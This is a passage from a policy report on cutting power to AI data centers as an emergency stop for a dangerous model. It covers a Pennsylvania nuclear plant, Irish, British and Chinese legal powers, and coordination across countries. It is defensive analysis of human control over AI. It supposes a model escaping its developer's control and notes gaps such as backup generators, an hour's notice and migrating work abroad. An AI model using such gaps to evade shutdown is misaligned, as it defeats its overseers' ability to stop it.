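3. **A shortage may affect other people first.** If PJM can't replace the lost power, it orders utilities to shed load. The utilities may well cut off homes and businesses before a data center on the transmission network.
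4. **Backup power takes over.** If the campus does lose its grid supply, its batteries and any generators can keep the servers running.

The old direct connection was meant to supply the data center without the grid, so stopping both reactors should have cut off that supply. But officials would have had to shut down 2,500 MW of generation to stop 300 MW of computing, and backup power might still have kept the servers running.

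Under either arrangement, opening the data center's own breakers is simpler than shutting down the reactors. It cuts off one customer, leaves the reactors available to everyone else and requires no finding about nuclear safety. It is also easier to reverse, because a reactor can take a day or more to return to full power after a sudden shutdown. The operator would still have to keep the backup generators off, as at any other campus.

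### What losing the data center does to a reactor

Disconnecting the data center should barely affect the reactor as long as the plant stays connected to the grid. The plant's generators keep producing the same amount of power, and the share that went to the data center flows to other customers. The plant sent its full output to the grid before the data center existed, so the transmission lines should normally be able to carry it.

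A 300 MW loss is about a thirteenth of what PJM lost in Virginia in July 2026. Based on the same estimate of the Eastern grid's stored energy, frequency would at first rise by less than 0.006 Hz per second. Voltage near the plant could rise more noticeably, and safety equipment needs it to stay within set limits. A NERC standard requires nuclear plants and transmission companies to agree on these limits. PPL should therefore warn the plant's control room as well as PJM before it opens the breakers.

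The serious case is if the plant loses its connection to the whole grid. The generators would suddenly have almost nowhere to send their power, and valves would close in a fraction of a second to keep the turbines from spinning too fast. Susquehanna's reactors boil water directly in the core, so pressure there would jump and collapse some of the steam bubbles. Water slows neutrons better than steam does, so the chain reaction would speed up. The protection system would automatically insert the control rods, while other valves would send some of the steam around the turbine to the condenser.

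The core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Each Susquehanna reactor produces about 3,950 MW of heat at full power. It would still produce roughly 250 MW just after shutdown and 50 to 60 MW an hour later. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and they normally run on grid power. Emergency diesel generators start if that fails.

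Exelon and AEP told FERC in their 2024 objection that nuclear plants "cannot operate without electricity and cannot be islanded from the system". American reactors generally aren't designed to power a neighboring data center without the grid, so opening all of the plant's grid breakers would probably trip both reactors and cut power to a directly connected campus too. Stopping a model this way would be reckless because it would take away the reactors' normal source of power for cooling, and it's unnecessary if someone can open the breakers on the data center's side.

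### Buying nuclear power without a direct connection

News reports often say that a nuclear plant will "power" a company's data centers when the company has only agreed to buy electricity. In October 2026, Google signed a 20-year power purchase agreement with Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear operator in the United States. The agreement supports 890 MW of uprates, changes that let existing reactors produce more electricity, at 11 reactors in PJM's region, an average of about 81 MW each, according to *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026). Constellation signed a similar agreement with Amazon at about the same time, bringing the total to almost 1,100 MW, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026).

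An agreement like this settles who pays for the electricity and doesn't require a cable from the reactor to the buyer. The reactors feed the grid, and a data center can take its power from a local utility, possibly hundreds of miles from the reactors. Canceling the contract would change the companies' bills and perhaps Constellation's plans for the uprates, but it would not cut off the data center's power.

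Shutting down the reactors would be even less useful. The 11 reactors produce roughly 1,000 MW each, so stopping them all would remove about 11,000 MW from PJM, nearly 7% of the demand it forecast for July 2, 2026. Google's data centers would stay connected while PJM tried to cover the shortfall, possibly by asking other customers to use less.

Officials choosing which breakers to open therefore need to know which utility serves each data center and where its lines enter the site. They can't learn this from a list of power purchase agreements, which could mislead them. Amazon's contract with Talen, for example, covers data centers across Pennsylvania as well as the campus beside Susquehanna. Each of the other data centers needs its own utility connection and would keep running if both of the plant's reactors stopped.

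## Powers to cut off data centers in Ireland, Great Britain and China

Shutting down an AI system in the United States may not be enough if its developer also uses data centers abroad. Ireland, Great Britain and China all have plans for cutting off large electricity customers, mostly to deal with shortages.

| | Ireland | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | EirGrid | National Energy System Operator (NESO) | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and a regional company in western Inner Mongolia |
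| Who may order a cut | EirGrid or ESB Networks | NESO, or a minister in a long shortage | Mainly provincial governments |
| Usual trigger | A shortage, or a risk that too many data centers will disconnect together | A shortage | An expected shortage |
| Who is cut first | Large users, if there is time to give an hour's notice | Groups of customers in turn | Wasteful and energy-intensive industry |
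| On-site generation | Backup at most data centers, plus power plants tied to new ones | Backup at most large data centers | Backup, plus direct wind and solar supply at some sites |

### Ireland's procedure for large users

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the national statistics office (CSO). They used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average load of about 875 MW. The energy regulator (CRU) cites a forecast that data centers will account for 31% of national demand by 2034.

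EirGrid operates Ireland's high-voltage transmission network, and ESB Networks operates the local distribution network. According to ESB Networks' *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy*, the data centers it has connected have about 2,000 MW of capacity on the transmission network and more than 440 MW on the distribution network. On average they use well under half of this capacity, so their load could grow a lot without new connections.

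EirGrid declares a system emergency when there is a high risk that supply won't meet demand. It can then order large users to reduce their load by up to 75% with one hour's notice, according to an official answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament. EirGrid had not given such an order in the previous year.

ESB Networks' *Distribution System Operator Load Shedding Plan* (2022) explains how this mandatory curtailment works for customers connected to its network at 110 kV or more. ESB Networks tells them how much to cut, by when and for how long. If a customer larger than 5 MW has full backup generation and doesn't comply, ESB Networks may disconnect it without further notice, ahead of other customers. A customer whose generators have failed can report this and may get more lenient treatment.

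If there isn't time to give an hour's notice, ESB Networks instead cuts off other customers in blocks of about 50 MW, up to a total of 1,500 MW, or about a quarter of peak demand. It tries to spare priority customers, which include everyone connected at 110 kV, so homes could lose power before a large data center does.

Mandatory curtailment would make a poor emergency stop, because an hour's notice is long enough to copy a large model elsewhere and the plan expects data centers to switch to their generators. The authority to disconnect a customer that ignores an order is more useful, but disconnection also cuts only the grid supply.

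### Curtailing Irish data centers when power is plentiful

EirGrid also has a reason to curtail data centers when there is no shortage. Most of them switch to backup power when a fault, even a distant one, disturbs the grid, and they stay on it for an extended period, according to EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through Overview Document* (2026). The same behavior removed 3,800 MW of load in Virginia in July.

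Ireland and Northern Ireland share a much smaller grid, and its two operators consider a sudden loss of more than 900 MW unsafe, according to a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, *Energy update new requirements for transmission connected demand facilities* (2026). *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold* (Sargent, 2026) puts the limit at 1,000 MW and reports that data centers' daily peak reached it in June. Either limit leaves Ireland little or no margin.

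The limit is so low because a sudden loss of demand would raise the frequency quickly on the island's grid. In recent years, EirGrid has kept at least 23 GW-seconds of energy stored in the island's spinning machines. By a rough calculation, losing 900 MW of demand at that minimum would initially raise the frequency by about 1 Hz per second, faster than a loss of 3,800 MW would in Texas.

At the end of June 2026, data centers received a new procedure that lets EirGrid tell them to reduce their load to stay within the limit. A proposed change to the grid rules would also require them to stay connected through faults. Data centers that can't yet comply could get a temporary exemption, usually with a monthly cap on their load based on their 2025 usage.

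This is one of the few existing powers to curtail data centers that doesn't depend on a shortage. But its purpose is to protect the grid, which may require EirGrid to remove only a hundred megawatts or so. Arthur Cox points out that EU law requires grid operators and regulators to apply these rules proportionately and without discrimination. An order against one company because of what its model was doing would be hard to defend under that requirement.

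The limit would also affect how Ireland carried out an emergency stop. Disconnecting every data center at once could cause the loss that EirGrid is trying to avoid. Disconnecting them in four steps of 250 MW, ten minutes apart, would take half an hour and should be much safer.

### Ireland's requirement for new power plants

The CRU adopted a new connection policy in December 2025, and EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) puts it into practice. Under these rules, a new data center needs a new source of dispatchable power, meaning generation or storage that can supply electricity on request. The requirements depend on the connection's size in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which roughly equal megawatts.

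| | 1 to 10 MVA | 10 MVA or more |
|---|---|---|
| Required capacity | The whole connection, after allowing for outages | The same |
| Where the plant connects | Behind the data center's meter | Separately, on the site or nearby on the grid |
| Mandatory curtailment | Exempt | Exempt |

A 30 MVA data center would need about 34.8 MW of dispatchable capacity, or less if it gets credit for wind or solar power. It must also match at least 80% of its annual use with new Irish renewable generation within six years of connecting. If the data center's power plant falls short, EirGrid can reduce the size of the data center's connection or end the agreement.

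This is a sensible way to protect the grid, because a data center that brings as much capacity as it uses shouldn't leave other customers short. But it also puts a power plant that can run for long periods close to the servers, and it exempts the data center from the curtailment procedure that older sites must follow.

The risk for an emergency stop is greatest at the smaller sites, because their plants are on the data center's side of the meter. If the equipment can run without the grid, the servers would stay on after the utility opened its breakers. A site just under 10 MVA could power about 7,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, enough to run many copies of a large model.

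The utility should be able to cut power to the larger sites without shutting down their plants, because each plant must have its own grid connection and meter. The plant can then keep supplying everyone else. EirGrid also controls the plant's output through its normal dispatch instructions. The plant could keep the data center running only if the owner had added a direct cable and suitable controls. Ireland is preparing a law on private electricity lines that may make this easier. These sites may also have ordinary backup generators.

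According to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), the CRU noted that data centers running mainly on their own fossil fuel, without a grid connection, go against government policy.

Cutting off the gas would also stop the new plants. Seventeen planned data centers would use as much gas as 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The CRU has proposed interruptible gas service for large new industrial customers, but would exempt power plants that sell into the electricity market. The larger data centers' plants have to take part in that market, so they would be exempt.

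Environmental groups have challenged the connection policy in the High Court. In November, the regulator denied that the policy breached climate law (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). If the groups win, EirGrid may have to change the rules again.

None of these procedures lets an Irish minister disconnect a data center because of a dangerous AI model. A new law might be the quickest solution, since the Irish parliament can act fast in a crisis. In 2008, it passed a guarantee for the country's banks within three days of the government announcing it.

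### Britain's rota for long shortages

In Great Britain, NESO balances the grid, and separate network companies own the wires and disconnect customers. For sudden shortages, NESO instructs those companies under the ordinary grid rules. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) is a plan for shortages that could last days or weeks.

The code divides customers into 18 groups, each with about 5% of demand. The groups lose power in turn for three hours at a time, and more of them are off at once if the shortage gets worse. Network companies must be ready to start this rota within 24 hours of a minister's decision. They can run a similar one without emergency powers if they have at least eight hours' warning of a shortage.

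Some sites stay connected throughout. Data centers "vital to the operation of Essential Services" are eligible for this protection, as are major hospitals, emergency control rooms and water treatment works. To qualify, a data center needs the support of the government's science and technology department. It must also show that it can't install backup generators, or that generators alone can't keep the essential service going. Most large data centers have generators, so they probably wouldn't qualify.

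The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but that doesn't exempt them from these tests. When its group's turn came, an ordinary AI data center would lose grid power and run on diesel for three hours.

A protected data center could have to do more to stop its AI work. Protected sites must reduce their consumption to what their critical function needs, as far as is reasonably practicable, so a data center that hosted hospital records and also trained AI models should pause the training. The government can ask for its consumption records afterwards, but that would be too late to stop a dangerous model.

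Protection is also weaker in a sudden emergency. In 2023 NESO published a proposal to allow, but not require, network companies to spare protected sites during fast cuts where technically feasible.

### British ministers' powers over electricity and fuel

The *Energy Act 1976* gives ministers much broader powers than those used in the rota. They can regulate or prohibit the production, supply, acquisition or use of electricity, natural gas, oil products and other fuels. Once the emergency powers are in force, ministers can also direct individual businesses, including by banning them from using energy for specified purposes.

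A minister could in principle forbid one company from using electricity, gas or diesel to train AI models. This would cover both the grid supply and the on-site generators under one law. The minister could also tell the local network company to stop supplying the site and excuse it from its contract.

The power can be used only after the monarch, acting on ministers' advice, declares an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. An AI attack on power plants would qualify, but an AI system escaping its developer's control would not qualify by itself. The declaration lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both houses approve it.

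Ministers can restrict energy use without a declaration if their purpose is to conserve energy. They have used this power to limit heating in many workplaces to 19°C. But they must first consult groups representing the people affected, and a court could easily reject an energy-saving order that was really aimed at one dangerous model.

Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* is quicker. It lets the minister direct a licensed electricity company, after consulting it, to do or not do a particular thing. The minister can keep the direction secret for national security reasons, which could help keep the developer from being warned. The power also covers companies that are exempt from needing a license to generate electricity, so it might apply to some data centers' own power plants.

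This power also requires a link to electricity. The minister can use it in an emergency that "is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies", or to keep electricity installations secure. But the law leaves it to the minister's opinion whether there is such an emergency, which would make an order easier to defend if an AI system had begun probing the grid's computers.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is probably the best existing legal basis for cutting power to a data center in an AI emergency when the grid itself is healthy. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption of health services or communications. In such an event, ministers can make temporary regulations with almost the same force as an act of Parliament. Those regulations could order a utility to disconnect a data center and the data center's operator to keep its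 generators off.

Ministers can make these regulations only if the need is urgent and they believe existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used this part of the act, so officials would have to write the first ones during the emergency. The proposed British shutdown amendment would apply in fewer situations, but it would require equipment and drills in advance.

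### China's rules on rationing

The Chinese government calls its system of electricity rationing "orderly power use". The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, issued rules for it in 2011 and replaced them in 2023 with broader rules on managing electricity demand. Rationing applies when officials expect a shortage that extra generation and voluntary reductions can't cover.

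In China, provincial governments direct the planning of load reductions. Each year, officials and grid companies list which customers may have to reduce their load and by how much. State Grid carries out the plans in most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid does so in five southern provinces and regions. Both companies belong to the central government.

Officials usually shift factories' working hours first, then restrict their power use at peak times, then limit it more generally, and disconnect whole circuits only as a last resort. Illegal projects, obsolete industries and companies that waste energy are among the first to lose power. Officials should protect households, hospitals, banks, telecommunications, government and military bodies, and major national projects. The rules don't clearly classify AI data centers, but one that serves the government or forms part of a national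 project has a good claim to protection.

The shortages of 2021 tested this system. Coal had become so expensive that many power plants lost money at regulated electricity prices and produced less. Some provinces were also restricting industry to meet energy-saving targets. By late September about 20 provinces were rationing power. Some factories in Guangdong could operate only two days a week, and aluminum, steel and cement plants elsewhere had to cut production.

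In Liaoning, in northeastern China, the grid company cut off homes without warning after wind generation fell, because restricting industry's power use had not been enough to keep the grid stable.

Protected companies can also be ordered to stop production. In August 2022, during a severe drought, Sichuan ordered industrial customers in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, starting at midnight the next day. The order included companies on the province's protected list and let them keep only the power they needed for safety. A provincial government can therefore stop a large amount of industry in about a day, though Sichuan did so during a real shortage and with the companies' knowledge.

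### Chinese law when the grid is healthy

The rationing rules wouldn't cover an AI emergency on a day with plenty of power. China's Electric Power Law requires suppliers to provide uninterrupted service when the system is working normally, except for repairs, lawful rationing and illegal use of electricity.

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, is a better basis for cutting off a data center. After an accident, the government in charge of the response can prohibit the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. After a "social safety incident", a category that includes terrorism, the government can control the supply of electricity and fuel in a particular area.

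The first of these powers could cover the servers and generators directly. The second could cut off the grid, gas and diesel together. Officials would still have to decide which kind of emergency a dangerous AI model counted as, and whether the harm had progressed far enough to justify using these powers before an attack. But neither power requires an electricity shortage, so Chinese officials have a clearer written basis for an emergency stop than the US Secretary of Energy does.

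### Who could disconnect Huawei's Horinger site

China has designated eight national computing hubs, partly to move data centers from crowded eastern cities to western regions with cheaper land and more renewable power. The Inner Mongolia hub includes a cluster of data centers at Horinger, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site there had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

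Inner Mongolia Power, not State Grid, runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia, including Hohhot. The regional government owns the company and could order it to cut the power. The central government would probably have to work through the regional government or send the order to Huawei.

If power were rationed, officials would probably restrict Horinger late, because Inner Mongolia has many smelters and other energy-intensive plants they could restrict first, and they are likely to treat a national hub as a priority. For an emergency stop, they would have to reverse that order and disconnect the data center while the smelters kept running.

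Shutting down the backup generators would need a separate order. China's national design standard for the most critical data centers calls for 12 hours of generator fuel, or less where deliveries are reliable. Sites used only for AI training may have less backup.

Rules that the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued in May 2025 also let a wind, solar or biomass plant supply a single customer through a dedicated line. For most grid-connected projects, the plant must cover at least 30% of the customer's annual electricity use, rising to 35% for new projects by 2030.

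A data center that uses 200 MW all year and gets 30% of its electricity from a wind farm this way would need about 170 MW of turbines, if they run at 35% of their capacity on average. After a grid cut, the wind farm could supply most of the site's power in a strong wind, if the batteries and controls could keep the voltage and frequency steady. It would supply nothing in calm weather. The wind farm is therefore a much less dependable backup than the plants that Ireland requires, but an emergency order should still cover the direct line.

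### How much political control adds

China's political system may make an order to cut power easier to carry out than the written law suggests. The state owns the main grid companies, the ruling Communist Party influences their managers' careers, and a large technology company has little chance of winning a court case against the central government. Quick obedience is therefore a reasonable inference, but no one has tested it on a leading AI developer.

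The closest precedent is China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining. On May 21, 2021, a central government committee called for a crackdown. On June 18, officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days, even though it was the rainy season, when the province's dams usually produce surplus power. This was very close to an emergency stop, because the officials targeted computers based on what they were computing.

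That case also shows the limits of political control. The order in Sichuan came four weeks after the central government's statement. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks mining, recorded no activity in China that July and August, but by September the country again had more than a fifth of the world total. Some miners had apparently carried on in secret and hidden their location. A campus as large as Horinger couldn't hide this way, though a smaller installation could.

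Huawei is also much more important to the government than the miners were. Officials might hesitate to shut down one of the company's main AI sites, especially at the request of the United States. They could suspect that the emergency was an excuse to slow down Chinese AI.

### How computing moves abroad after a cut

China's Bitcoin mining ban caused one of the largest recorded movements of computing between countries. The Cambridge group estimated that China had about 46% of global Bitcoin mining in April 2021. By the end of August, the United States had 35% and Kazakhstan had 18%. The network's total computing power fell by about half in the early summer and recovered by December.

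Miners had to ship their machines or buy new ones, which took months. AI work can move much faster if the developer already has chips and a copy of the model in another country. Cloud companies build their services so that another region can take over when one fails, and they could redirect users' questions from Dublin to London or Virginia within minutes. Moving a large training run is harder, because the run needs thousands of suitable chips in one place and might have to displace other work.

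How much work a developer could move to other countries depends mainly on its spare capacity. Suppose it has the same number of chips in each of three countries and uses 70% of them. If one country cuts the power, the other two can take over nearly all the work, and the developer's computing falls by only 5%. If two countries cut the power, it falls by 52%. The first country's order may therefore achieve very little, and a second country's could be far more effective.

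Moving work into or out of China would be harder. American export controls limit the supply of NVIDIA's best chips there, and software written for those chips needs changes before it runs well on Huawei's. A model developed in the United States could move to Ireland or Britain much more easily than to Horinger.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the large data centers around Dublin and London, so the American government could also order their U.S. headquarters to stop a model running in one of them. This might work before Irish or British officials had agreed on a power cut. If it failed, the local utilities could still cut the power.

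### Cutting power in several countries together

The ordinary procedures in the three countries have very different timetables. Ireland gives large users an hour's notice, British network companies have up to 24 hours to prepare a rota, and Chinese provinces plan most of their rationing in advance. The governments would instead need to agree on a single time to cut power and cut the data links first, as with campuses in several American states.

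Chinese law also lets officials temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major social safety incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Ireland and Britain would have to include the data links in whatever emergency law they used.

The Irish and British grid operators would also need to coordinate. Three undersea cables, each able to carry about 500 MW, connect the island of Ireland to Great Britain. Ireland could use any spare capacity on them to export some of the power its data centers no longer needed, which would make its cut safer. But NESO would have to plan for this extra supply arriving while British data centers were also disconnecting. The much larger British grid could probably manage this if Ireland disconnected its data centers in small steps.

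Trust may be a bigger problem than timing. A country that shut down its AI data centers while others kept theirs running could fall behind in a field that governments consider vital to their security. It could also lose business permanently, as happened with China's miners. Each government would therefore want proof that the others had acted.

Utility meters alone wouldn't prove that a campus had shut down, because they can't show whether its generators are running. Satellites can detect heat from cooling equipment and some power plants, but they may pass over at the wrong time or be blocked by cloud. The most reliable proof would come from inspectors at the largest sites, with access to both the generators and the servers. Governments would have to agree on that access before an emergency, because a model could be copied before an inspector could travel from Washington to Horinger.
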